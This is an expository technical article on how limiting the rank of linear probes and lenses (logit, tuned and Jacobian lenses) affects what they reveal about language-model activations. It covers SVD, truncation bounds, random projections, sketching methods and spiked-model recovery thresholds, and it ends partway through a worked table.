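# When low-rank probes and lenses preserve or distort what a language model's activations contain

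## What are probes and lenses, and what does limiting their rank mean?

Probes and lenses are readouts, meaning linear maps from a language model's activations to something a person can interpret. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) groups them in the same way. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the long vector of numbers that the model holds for a token at a given layer. Researchers train a probe on labelled examples to predict a chosen property from activations, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. A lens turns an activation from the middle of the model into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, so that a person can look at the highest-scoring tokens.

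A linear map is a matrix, and the matrix is large for a large model, so researchers often limit its rank, the number of independent directions it can pass from input to output. A low-rank readout takes less memory to store and gives a person fewer directions to inspect. But it may also lose structure that the model has, or show an artifact, which is a tidy pattern that comes from the method or the data sample.

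### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token position a transformer keeps one running vector, the residual stream, whose length d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer computes an update from the current vector and adds it back:

h₍ₗ₊₁₎ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l and Fₗ is that layer's computation. The activation at any depth is the token's original embedding plus every update so far. After the last layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

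*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. Components take input from it and add output to it through linear maps, and a single attention head (the component that moves information between token positions) often works in a subspace of only 64 or 128 dimensions. Different components can therefore use separate subspaces of the same vector without interfering. The stream also has no privileged basis, which means that rotating it, along with every matrix that acts on it or adds to it, would not change the model's behavior. So there is no general reason to expect any single number in an activation to mean anything by itself. Researchers instead look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of all d numbers, and the rank of a readout limits how many independent directions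 it can respond to.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe for image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer placed at many points in a network. The formula is

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the activation, the matrix A has one row per label, and b is a vector of offsets. Training adjusts A and b and leaves the model itself untouched. On ResNet-50, an image network, the probes' validation error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they tested.

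That result is possible, even though a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, because the classes become easier for a linear map to separate with depth. A probe measures this accessibility, not whether the model uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats this distinction as the main limit on what probing can establish.

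### Three lenses

The logit lens dates from 2020 and applies the model's own final step to an earlier activation:

p = softmax(W · norm(h))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that using the logit lens amounts to setting the updates from all the remaining layers to zero. The logit lens requires no training, and on GPT-2 its predictions converge fairly smoothly on the model's final answer. It is much less reliable on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where they found that in more than half the layers its top token was often the input token.

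"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also measured the logit lens's bias, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P. It is the sum over all tokens v of P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. When token probabilities were averaged over many positions, the logit lens's average on GPT-Neo-2.7B was about 4 to 5 bits from the model's own at most layers. By comparison, the smallest and largest models tested from the Pythia family differed by 0.0068 bits. One cause of the logit lens's errors is drift, meaning that the same feature may be represented differently at different depths.

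The tuned lens corrects for drift by inserting a learned map, the translator, before the model's final step:

p = softmax(W · norm(Th + c))

Each layer has its own d × d matrix T and offset vector c. Training minimises the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's distribution, so it needs no human labels. Belrose and colleagues start T at the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, so the tuned lens begins training as a logit lens. Keeping W fixed also leaves far fewer parameters to train, because T has only d rows, while a new probe onto the vocabulary would need a row for each of 50,000 to 250,000 tokens.

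Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaced the learned translator with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities; in this case it records how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in an intermediate activation changes slightly. They computed it for a source position and for every position from there onwards, then averaged over positions and over a thousand prompts to obtain one matrix J per layer. The Jacobian lens is

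p = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Each row of WJ is the J-lens vector for one token, a direction in activation space that, on average across contexts, pushes the model towards producing that token now or later. The tuned lens has a different purpose, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction even when the activation still holds an intermediate step.

The three lenses differ in their linear part and use the model's normalisation and softmax unchanged. Questions about rank concern the linear part.

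### Rank, norms and effective rank

To illustrate the quantities involved, let M be a toy readout matrix that takes an activation of three numbers and returns scores for three tokens. Its rows are (2, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece takes the activation's component along an input direction v, multiplies it by a singular value σ, and sends the result out along an output direction u. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention the singular values run from largest to smallest. For M they are 3, 1 and 0. The value 3 belongs to the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the value 1 to (1, −1, 0)/√2. (Input and output directions coincide in this example, which is not true of most matrices.)

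The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so M has rank 2. The third number in the activation has no effect on the scores. The operator norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector, which equals the top singular value, 3. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, which is √10, or about 3.16. The squared singular values also add up to 10. People often call the share of this total that a set of directions accounts for its energy. The leading direction of M accounts for 9/10 of the total.

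Cutting M down to its leading direction keeps 90% of its energy and leaves a matrix with rows (1.5, 1.5, 0), (1.5, 1.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). No other rank-1 matrix is closer to M in either norm. But M maps the activation (1, 0, 5) to the scores (2, 1, 0), while the rank-1 matrix maps it to (1.5, 1.5, 0). Tokens one and two now tie for every activation, because their scores differed only along the discarded direction.

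Rank is also sensitive to small amounts of noise, which could change M's third singular value from 0 to 0.001 and so raise its rank to 3. Two smoother measures, the effective rank and the participation ratio, would barely change. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Here the resulting fractions are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so the effective rank is exp(−0.75 ln 0.75 − 0.25 ln 0.25) ≈ 1.75. The participation ratio is the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares, which is (3 + 1)²/(9 + 1) = 1.6. Both measures equal 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and 2 when two are equal and the rest are zero.

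*ERank in Latent Space as an Image-Complexity and Richness Measure* (Smirnov, Kononov and colleagues, 2026) treats the effective rank and the participation ratio as members of one family. The participation ratio gives less weight to small values and never exceeds the effective rank. The paper's formulas use the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which correspond to squared singular values of the centred data. Squaring singular values of 3 and 1 to get 9 and 1 lowers the effective rank from 1.75 to 1.38 and the participation ratio from 1.6 to 1.22, so either figure is hard to interpret without knowing which values it was computed from. The paper also proves that adding equal noise in every direction pushes the effective rank up towards the full dimension, so a high value can reflect noise as easily as rich structure.

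### Truncation, low-rank training and projection

The phrase "low-rank readout" covers three operations that choose their directions in different ways.

Truncation starts from a finished readout and keeps only its r largest singular directions, as in the cut to M above. The choice depends only on the readout's weights. But a direction's effect on the output is its singular value times the activation's component along it, and that component can be large where the singular value is small. Of M's two working directions, the activation (10, −8, 5) lies mostly along the weaker one. M maps it to (12, −6, 0), but the truncated matrix, which drops that direction, maps it to (3, 3, 0). Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that J's singular values do not determine how much of the variation in activations its directions explain, which can be arbitrarily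 little or arbitrarily much. They also showed that each J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of J's singular input directions, so dropping one of these changes the vector of every token that draws on it.

Low-rank training limits the rank from the start, and the training loss determines the directions. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) writes the probe matrix as a product A = LR, where R reduces the activation to r numbers and L turns those into label scores. Even without a set limit, a probe's rank cannot exceed its number of labels. Their part-of-speech probe had 45 labels, so limits above 45 had no effect on its rank. A yes-or-no probe needs only one direction.

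For lenses, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, train a translator of the form

T = I + (α/r)BC

where I is the identity, C is an r × d matrix, B is a d × r matrix and α is a fixed scale. The name "rank-64 lens" can mislead here. The identity lets all d directions through, so T generally has full rank, and the limit falls only on how far the lens may depart from the logit lens. A translator of this kind also differs from a truncated one of the same nominal rank, and in their tests it came considerably closer to the model's predictions.

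To limit rank by projection, the researcher picks an r × d matrix P, reduces each activation h to z = Ph, and trains a probe on z. The complete readout has rank at most r and depends only on the directions that P keeps. Researchers usually choose P with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses 64 components, and *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) uses 100.

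PCA doesn't use the labels, so applying it before a probe assumes that the property of interest lies along high-variance directions. *Rhetorical Questions* argues that later components explain so little variance that they are unlikely to add useful signal. This is plausible for some properties and wrong for others. In *H-Probes* (2026), which looks for tree structure in activations, ten components captured about 90% of the variance in most layers, yet the probes still improved substantially when given more components. Belrose and colleagues note that activations often contain a few "rogue dimensions" of very high variance, and PCA will prioritize these whether or not they are relevant to the property.

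A random matrix P is chosen without regard to the data, so it does not favor high-variance directions. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) projects hidden states onto 64 random directions, using the same matrix for every layer, so that repeated covariance estimates take less compute and are more stable. The paper explicitly does not claim that the states are really 64-dimensional. The same caution applies to many uses of low rank. The chosen r is a setting of the tool, and using it to support a claim about the model requires separate evidence.

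### Reasons for limiting rank

Probe size was a concern from the beginning. Alain and Bengio found that early layers of Inception v3, another image network, had a few million features each, so one probe could take up gigabytes. They suggested using a fixed random subset of the features or averaging over image positions. They were less enthusiastic about a learned projection, because the projection matrix might need more storage than the probe.

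In a lens, a full translator has d² + d parameters per layer and a rank-r translator has 2dr + d, counting the offset vector in both. At d = 4,096 and r = 64, that is about 16.8 million against 0.53 million. The reduction grows with the size of the model and the number of places to read from. Pettyjohn and colleagues fitted 482 lenses to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and they calculate that covering the 405-billion-parameter version as densely with full translators would take more than 200 billion parameters. The advantage disappears at r = d/2, where the two factors together have as many parameters as the matrix they replace. Truncating a full readout doesn't make training any less work, because the full readout has to be fitted first.

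A second reason to limit a probe's rank is to reduce its capacity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang gave each distinct word a random tag and trained probes to predict the tags from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. The tags had no linguistic meaning, but a linear probe still predicted them with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for real parts of speech. A probe can therefore succeed partly by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. A lower rank limit leaves it fewer parameters for storing those labels.

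Limiting rank also makes the result easier to read, because a person can examine ten directions one at a time but not four thousand. *H-Probes* kept ten components partly because deleting directions had sharper effects at that rank. This reason for limiting rank calls for the most caution, since a short, orderly set of directions looks equally convincing whether its structure comes from the model or from the compression.

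### Four things a smaller readout may preserve

The most common test of a low-rank probe or lens is whether limiting its rank preserves its predictions. For a probe, this means measuring accuracy on held-out examples. For a lens, it means measuring the KL divergence from the model's final distribution, or how often the low-rank and full-rank lenses agree on the top token.

People who use lenses often look at the ranked list of tokens. The order of that list can change even when the KL divergence is small, because the divergence gives little weight to improbable tokens. If the full lens assigns three tokens the probabilities 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04 and the compressed lens assigns them 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, the divergence is only about 0.008 nats (0.012 bits), even though the second and third tokens have swapped places. That swap would matter to an analyst looking for a suspicious word just below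 the top of the list. Rank correlations such as Kendall's τ, which counts how many pairs of tokens stay in the same order, measure such changes directly.

Limiting the rank may change the directions themselves. This matters because researchers often study a probe's weight vector or a token's J-lens vector in its own right, comparing it across layers or treating it as the model's representation of a concept. The angle between the original direction and the low-rank one measures the change. For several directions, the comparison is between the subspaces they span.

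Finally, a compressed readout can preserve the effect of intervening, which means that acting on its directions changes the model's output in the same way as acting on the original directions. One standard intervention erases a direction w from an activation h by subtracting the component along w, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. Another replaces that component with the one from a different input.

Predictions can survive perfectly while directions do not. Suppose that two numbers in an activation are always equal, so that every activation the model produces has the form h = (t, t), and compare two readouts:

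a = (2, 0) gives a·h = 2t  
b = (0, 2) gives b·h = 2t

The perpendicular directions a and b both give the reading t on every activation (t, t), so no test on the model's own activations can distinguish them. Suppose the later layers use only the first number. Erasing a then turns (t, t) into (0, t) and changes the output, while erasing b turns it into (t, 0) and leaves the output unchanged.

Real activations have strongly correlated directions. Pettyjohn and colleagues point out that a translator has to be accurate only on activations that the model produces, and that its errors matter only if they survive the final normalisation and unembedding. Two translators can therefore be far apart in Frobenius norm and still give almost identical predictions.

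Intervention results can also be misleading. If the later layers could work equally well from either number in the example, erasing one might leave the output intact even though the model had been using it. Barez and colleagues warn against treating an unchanged output as proof that information is unused. Belrose and colleagues measured how well the tuned lens matched the model's final prediction, then separately deleted the directions with the most influence on the lens to see whether the model's own output also changed.

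## How far can a compressed readout drift from the original?

A compressed readout can be close to the original as a matrix and still give very different outputs on the model's activations. The reverse can also happen. Exact results exist for both kinds of distance, and they lead to different choices of which directions to keep.

### The best low-rank matrix

Let M be any readout matrix with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and let Mᵣ be its truncation to rank r. According to the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank r is closer to M than Mᵣ, in either the operator norm or the Frobenius norm. The theorem also gives the distance that remains:

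‖M − Mᵣ‖ = σᵣ₊₁  
‖M − Mᵣ‖_F = √(σᵣ₊₁² + σᵣ₊₂² + …)

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, prove the first line by counting dimensions. If the input has n dimensions, a matrix B of rank r maps a subspace of dimension n − r to zero. The top r + 1 input directions of M span a subspace of dimension r + 1. These dimensions add up to more than n, so some unit vector z lies in both subspaces. B maps z to zero, while M maps it to a vector of length at least σᵣ₊₁, so the two matrices differ by at least σᵣ₊₁.

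For a readout, this means ‖Mh − Mᵣh‖ ≤ σᵣ₊₁‖h‖ for every activation h. The earlier toy matrix comes close to this limit for the activation (10, −8, 5), where the rank-1 truncation gave an error of length 12.7. The matrix's second singular value is 1, so the limit is the activation's length, 13.7.

Even the best low-rank approximation of a readout works well only when the readout's singular values fall off quickly. If a 4,096 × 4,096 readout had equal singular values, its best rank-64 approximation would keep 1.6% of the energy. For some activations, the error would be as large as if the readout had been replaced with the zero matrix.

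Even a good approximation can contain things the original lacks. Bandeira and colleagues treat each color channel of a garden photograph as a matrix and truncate it. At rank 10 the main features are visible, but so are stripes and smears that are not in the photograph. At rank 100 the copy looks very much like the original, except for small artifacts on a curbstone.

### Weighting the error by the activations

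The Eckart–Young theorem takes no account of which activations occur. Suppose that a rank-r matrix N replaces M, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. (The mean can go into the readout's offset vector.) The average squared error in the output is then

E‖Mh − Nh‖² = tr[(M − N) Σ (M − N)ᵀ] = ‖(M − N)Σ^(1/2)‖_F²

This is again a Frobenius norm, but with each direction weighted by how much the activations vary along it. The best N therefore comes from truncating MΣ^(1/2) instead of M, then multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) to undo the weighting. Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues prove in *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) that this choice is optimal at every rank. The remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values dropped from MΣ^(1/2).

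A two-dimensional example shows how much the weighting can matter. Let M = diag(3, 1), which is the toy matrix written in its singular directions, omitting the direction it maps to zero. Suppose the activations have variance 0.01 along the first direction and 4 along the second.

| Direction | Singular value of M | Activation variance | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.01 | 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 |
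| Second | 1 | 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Plain truncation to rank 1 keeps the first direction, because 3 is larger than 1, and loses 4 of the 4.09 units of output variance, or about 98%. Weighted truncation to rank 1 uses MΣ^(1/2) = diag(0.3, 2), so it keeps the second direction and loses about 2%. Yet the matrix from plain truncation is closer to M in both norms.

Weighted truncation simplifies to N = UᵣUᵣᵀM, where Uᵣ holds the top r output directions of MΣ^(1/2). This means a researcher can run the full readout on a sample of activations, apply PCA to the outputs and keep the top r components. Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression, in which the best rank-limited linear prediction of several targets is the ordinary least-squares prediction projected onto its own leading components. Applying PCA to the activations is different because it doesn't take the readout into account.

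Engineers who compress language models have largely moved to the weighted version. The reason, according to Solgi, Madinei and colleagues (2025) in *Activation-Informed Pareto-Guided Low-Rank Compression for Efficient LLM/VLM*, is that some layers' weights are not close to low rank, while activations have shown low-rank structure. But even an optimal truncation can do damage. They tested SVD-LLM, an earlier method that truncates weighted matrices in this way, on LLaMA-2-7B. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, rose from 5.11 to 7.70 at 20% compression and to 14.95 at 40%. Those errors accumulate across the model's layers, which doesn't happen when only a readout is compressed.

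The weighted error is also an average, so minimizing it mostly preserves the readout of common activations. In the example, the activation (1, 0) lies ten standard deviations from the mean along the first direction. The full readout maps it to (3, 0), but the weighted rank-1 version maps it to (0, 0). A researcher looking for rare behavior might be interested in that activation. Since Σ has to be estimated from sample text, the weighted version is optimal only for activations that resemble the sample.

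### Random projections and distances

The usual justification for projecting activations onto random directions is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Given n points and a distortion η between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees a linear map to m dimensions that keeps every squared distance between the points within a factor of 1 ± η, provided that

m ≥ 4 ln n / (η²/2 − η³/3)

The original dimension does not appear in the formula. In the proof that Bandeira and colleagues give, a suitably scaled random projection distorts the distance between any one pair of points by more than η with probability at most 2/n². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that no pair is distorted by more than η is at least 1/n. A slightly larger m makes success likely on the first attempt.

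The numbers are less encouraging for activations. For a million activations and 10% distortion, the formula requires about 11,800 dimensions, which is more than a model with d = 4,096 has. At 50% distortion, it requires 663. With 64 random directions and 50% distortion, it covers only three activations.

These figures are sufficient but not necessary, and the distortion is typically smaller. For a single pair, a Gaussian projection to m dimensions typically changes the squared distance by a fraction of √(2/m), which is about 18% at m = 64. That may be accurate enough for a rough comparison of layers, but it doesn't limit the error for the worst pairs.

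Probes also depend on dot products more than on distances. Let w be a probe direction and h an activation, both scaled to length 1. If the projection keeps ‖w + h‖² and ‖w − h‖² within a factor of 1 ± η of their original values, the dot product w·h can still change by up to η in absolute terms. If two classes differ by only 0.05 in their dot product with w, a distortion of 10% could hide the difference completely. Training a new probe on the projected activations may recover some of what was lost, but the lemma does not guarantee this.

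The lemma covers a fixed list of points, but a readout also has to work on new activations. A subspace embedding provides a stronger guarantee. *Sketching as a Tool for Numerical Linear Algebra* (Woodruff, 2014) defines it as a matrix S that keeps ‖Sx‖² within a factor of 1 ± η of ‖x‖² for every x in a given subspace. For a k-dimensional subspace, the number of dimensions needed is proportional to k/η², plus a term for the failure probability. With k = 64 and η = 0.1, k/η² is 6,400, again more than 4,096. Real activations also aren't confined to 64 dimensions.

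Subspace embeddings are more useful for reducing the number of training examples. To fit a least-squares probe, a researcher can replace n labelled activations with a smaller number of random mixtures of them. Woodruff shows that a number of mixtures proportional to d/η² gives a fit whose error is within a factor of 1 + η of the best possible. At d = 4,096 and η = 0.1, that is 409,600 times a constant, so the method helps only with very large datasets. The guarantee covers the fit's error but not the probe's direction, and quite different directions can fit equally well, as the earlier example with two equal numbers showed.

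### Sketches of a whole matrix

Random vectors can also help find the leading directions of a large matrix A, such as a full lens or a table of activations. The randomised SVD multiplies A by r random vectors, which gives r random mixtures of its columns. Directions with large singular values dominate these mixtures. The method then finds an orthonormal basis Q for the mixtures and replaces A with QQᵀA, which has rank at most r.

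Halko, Martinsson and Tropp (2009), in *Finding structure with randomness*, bounded the expected error. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *How to reduce dimension with PCA and random projections?*, who study how sketching weakens a faint signal, quote the bound in a form equivalent to

E‖A − QQᵀA‖ ≤ [1 + 4√r · √min(n, p) / (r − k − 1)] σₖ₊₁

where A is n × p and k is the number of directions that the user wants. The extra r − k random vectors make it more likely that the mixtures cover all k of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with k = 64 and r = 128, the bracket is

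1 + 4 × 11.3 × 64 / 63 ≈ 47

The expected error is at most about 47 times the 65th singular value, σ₆₅. Since QQᵀ is a projection, the error can never exceed the largest singular value, σ₁, which is also the error from replacing A with zero. The bound therefore adds information only if σ₁ is more than about 47 times σ₆₅. When the spectrum is flat, with singular values that fall slowly, the bound is weaker than the σ₁ limit, which was known before running the algorithm. Yang and colleagues similarly say the bound "has limited implications" for data in which the signal is only slightly stronger than the noise.

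Halko and colleagues partly remedy this by multiplying by (AAᵀ)^q A instead of A, which raises each singular value to the power 2q + 1 and leaves the output directions unchanged. With q = 1, a singular value twice as large as another becomes eight times as large, so the leading directions are easier to find. For k = 64 and a rank-128 result, their error bound falls from about 47 times σ₆₅ to 3.6 times with q = 1 and 2.2 times with q = 2. This makes the sketch almost as good as exact truncation to rank 64, but that truncation is itself poor if σ₆₅ is close to σ₁.

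In the Frobenius norm, the expected error with the same k and r is at most 1.42 times that of the best rank-64 matrix. This factor is much smaller than 47, but it multiplies the combined size of all the discarded directions, which is most of the matrix when the spectrum is flat.

Frequent Directions is a sketching method without randomness. Ghashami, Liberty and colleagues (2015), in *Frequent Directions*, read a matrix A one row at a time and maintain a sketch B with r rows. Each new row goes into an empty slot of the sketch. The algorithm then computes the SVD of B and subtracts the smallest squared singular value from all the squared singular values, which empties a slot for the next row. Each subtraction removes r times as much from the sketch's total energy as from any single direction, so no direction can lose too much. For every unit vector x and every k below r,

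0 ≤ ‖Ax‖² − ‖Bx‖² ≤ ‖A − Aₖ‖_F² / (r − k)

If the rows of A are activations, ‖Ax‖² is their total energy along x. The left side of the inequality means that the sketch B never overstates this energy. A strong direction in B is therefore at least as strong in the data, although it may still be noise.

The right side limits how much the sketch can miss. With r = 128 and k = 0, it could miss up to 1/128 of the total energy, or about 0.8%, along any direction, so a feature with a smaller share could disappear from the sketch altogether. If all 4,096 directions had equal energy, this limit would be 32 times the energy of any one of them. Keeping the top 64 directions of a 128-row sketch gives at most twice the squared Frobenius error of the best rank-64 approximation. Ghashami and colleagues also prove that no method that reads the rows one at a time can do better by more than a constant factor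 with the same memory.

### From matrix error to the top token

A person using a lens sees ranked tokens, so we need to know how compression error affects the ranking. If compression changes each token's logit (its score before the softmax) by at most ε, the top token can lose at most ε and any rival can gain at most ε. The top token therefore stays the same whenever its lead is greater than 2ε. With ε = 0.2, a lead of 0.5 guarantees the same top token, but a lead of 0.3 does not.

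Two tokens lower in the ranking also keep their order if their logits differ by more than 2ε. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and many of their logits are close together, so a compression that preserves the top token can easily change which token ranks twentieth.

A limit on logit changes also limits the KL divergence. If P is the full lens's distribution and each logit changes by some amount δᵥ, the divergence of the compressed distribution from P is

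ln E_P[exp(δᵥ)] − E_P[δᵥ]

Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, shows that the divergence is at most ε²/2 when every δᵥ lies between −ε and ε. At ε = 0.2 this limit is 0.02 nats, but the top token can still change if its lead was 0.3.

The matrix bounds give a value for ε. If M maps activations straight to logits, the error in one token's logit is the dot product of h with that token's row of M − N, so its size is at most the length of that row times ‖h‖. For plain truncation, σᵣ₊₁‖h‖ is always a valid ε, though often a very loose one.

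Weighted truncation limits only the average squared error, so it guarantees a small error for only some of the activations. If the average is 0.01, at most a quarter of activations can have a squared error above 0.04. On the others, which make up at least three quarters, no logit moves by more than 0.2, so a logit that leads another by more than 0.4 stays ahead. We can't tell from the average which activations have the larger errors.

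The normalisation that follows the compressed matrix in most lenses also affects the error. In many models it rescales the vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each number by a learned weight. Let x be the full translator's output and y the compressed one's. Then

‖x/‖x‖ − y/‖y‖‖ ≤ 2‖x − y‖/‖x‖

so the size of the error relative to x is what counts. An error that only changes the length of x has no effect. The same absolute error does more harm when x is short.

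Normalisation can also alter components that truncation left unchanged. Suppose the full translator outputs (3, 4) and the truncated one outputs (3, 0). Rescaling to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), so the first component is now two thirds larger in the truncated output. The components that the truncated lens keeps therefore look stronger than they do in the full lens.

Compressing the model itself introduces errors that later layers can amplify. Solgi and colleagues bound the resulting change in the model's loss, to first order, by multiplying each layer's weighted error by the largest stretch that each later layer can apply and by the sensitivity of the loss to the final output. If each of 30 later layers could stretch an error by a factor of 1.2, the error could grow by a factor of about 237. Similar amplification can occur when a researcher edits an activation along a compressed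 direction and lets the model continue, but not when a readout only observes the model.

### Readouts that invert a covariance

Distance-preserving projections do not guarantee that a readout stays close to its original value if it multiplies by Σ⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the activations. One such readout is a least-squares probe. For centred activations and labels, its output on an activation h is hᵀΣ⁻¹c, where c is the average of each activation times its label. Another is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is hᵀΣ⁻¹h. It measures how unusual an activation is by comparing its deviation in each direction with how much activations usually vary in that direction.

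Inverting the covariance matrix Σ gives the most weight to the directions that vary least. A deviation of 0.1 along a direction with variance 0.0001 is ten standard deviations. A random projection mixes that direction with others whose variance may be 1, and a deviation of 0.1 is small compared with their normal variation. The projection can therefore preserve the length of every activation quite well and still hide the anomaly.

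The average squared Mahalanobis distance over the data used to compute the covariance Σ always equals the rank of Σ. It is 4,096 for activations that fill 4,096 dimensions, and 64 after any projection to 64 dimensions that recomputes the covariance. Multiplying the projected squared distances by 64 would restore the average but not the individual values.

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows when projection preserves such quantities. Influence functions estimate how a training example affects a model's loss on a test example. They have the form gᵀF⁻¹g′, where g and g′ are gradients and F is a matrix describing the curvature of the loss. The algebra is the same as for a least-squares probe, with F in place of Σ. Hu and colleagues proved that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is not enough to justify projecting the gradients, though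 earlier work had often relied on it. Without regularisation, the projection preserves all scores between gradients in the range of F only if it loses none of the directions in that range, which takes at least rank(F) dimensions. With fewer, some score that should be positive becomes zero, so no percentage bound on the error is possible.

Ridge regularisation, which replaces F with F + λI, relaxes this requirement. Directions with eigenvalues far below λ then have little effect on the inverse, so the projection can afford to distort them. The number of dimensions needed depends on

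d_λ = the sum over eigenvalues λⱼ of λⱼ / (λⱼ + λ)

Hu and colleagues call this the effective dimension, d_λ. Unlike the effective rank defined earlier, it depends on the chosen λ. If F has ten eigenvalues of 1 and 4,086 of 0.001, the effective dimension is about 50 at λ = 0.1 and about 2,050 at λ = 0.001. A projection to m dimensions gives accuracy η when m is of the order of d_λ/η². Hu and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian projections, this scaling cannot be improved in the worst case.

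They also identified an error they call leakage. A test gradient may have a component outside the range of F, in directions that no training gradient used. This component doesn't affect the exact score, but a random projection mixes it with the directions inside the range, so the projected score can be nonzero when the true one is zero. Leakage shrinks roughly as 1/√m. A probe could have a corresponding error when a new activation contains something absent from the training set.

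In experiments on small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples, the approximation error began to fall once m reached the order of d_λ, as the theory predicts. Stronger regularisation made the projected scores match the unprojected ones more closely, but an intermediate λ usually gave the best results on a standard test of how well influence scores work in practice.

### The full readout as the reference point

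The bounds above all measure how far a compressed readout is from the full one, so even a tight bound doesn't show that either readout is accurate or useful. Hu and colleagues make this distinction for influence functions. Their theory permits discarding directions of low curvature because doing so hardly changes the regularised score, but they cite other work suggesting that the same directions may be important for predicting what happens when a training example is removed.

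A compressed readout can drift far from the original without losing anything useful, since the discarded part may have been noise that the full readout had fitted. A small drift also doesn't show that a readout is sound. For example, a low-rank copy of Hewitt and Liang's probe for random word tags could match the original probe exactly, and it would then predict the meaningless tags just as well.

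## When is a feature strong enough to be recovered from limited data?

The full readout is an estimate from a finite sample of activations. If the sample is too small, the readout's leading directions mostly reflect noise, and a low-rank version that keeps only those directions keeps the noise. The spiked model, from random matrix theory, gives exact formulas for how much of a true direction can be recovered from a sample of a given size.

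### The spiked model

Suppose a researcher collects n activations of p numbers each. (This p is the dimension that earlier formulas call d.) In the simplest spiked model, every activation has the form

h = √ℓ · s · u + ε

where u is a fixed direction of length 1 that represents the feature. The score s varies from one activation to the next with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε is noise with variance 1 in every direction. The activations therefore have variance 1 + ℓ along u and variance 1 along every direction at right angles to it. The number ℓ is the strength of the spike. To estimate u, the researcher runs PCA and takes the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix.

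With unlimited data, every noise direction would have an eigenvalue of 1. In a finite sample, the noise eigenvalues spread out. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, they fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², where γ = p/n. This range is called the bulk, and its upper end is the noise edge. When p is larger than n, there are also p − n eigenvalues equal to zero.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché discovered in 2005 that a spike has to reach a certain strength before it changes the top of the spectrum at all. Yang and colleagues state the resulting formulas, which hold when ℓ > √γ:

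top sample eigenvalue → (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ)  
squared cosine between the estimated and true directions → (1 − γ/ℓ²) / (1 + γ/ℓ)

When ℓ ≤ √γ, the top eigenvalue is at the noise edge and the squared cosine goes to zero. The detection threshold is therefore √γ, and halving it requires four times as many samples. The formulas are exact only in the limit where n and p grow together at a fixed ratio, but Yang and colleagues' simulations match them closely with a few thousand rows and 800 dimensions.

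The threshold comes from chance correlations. In any finite sample, an activation's component along u has some covariance with its component along each noise direction. These p − 1 covariances are individually small, but together they form a vector whose squared length is about (1 + ℓ)γ. PCA cannot distinguish chance covariance from true covariance, so it tilts its estimate of u towards this vector. If the tilt is small, the squared tangent of its angle is about (1 + ℓ)γ/ℓ², which agrees with the cosine formula.

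### An example with 4,096 dimensions

In this example, p = 4,096 and ℓ = 3, so the feature's direction has four times the variance of any other. The table shows what PCA finds at four sample sizes.

| Samples n | γ | Noise edge | Top eigenvalue | Squared cosine | Variance along the estimate in new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 4.33 | 0.90 | 3.69 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4 | 5.33 | 0.67 | 3.00 |
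| 1,024 | 4 | 9 | 9.33 | 0.24 | 1.71 |
| 455 | 9 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 1.00 |

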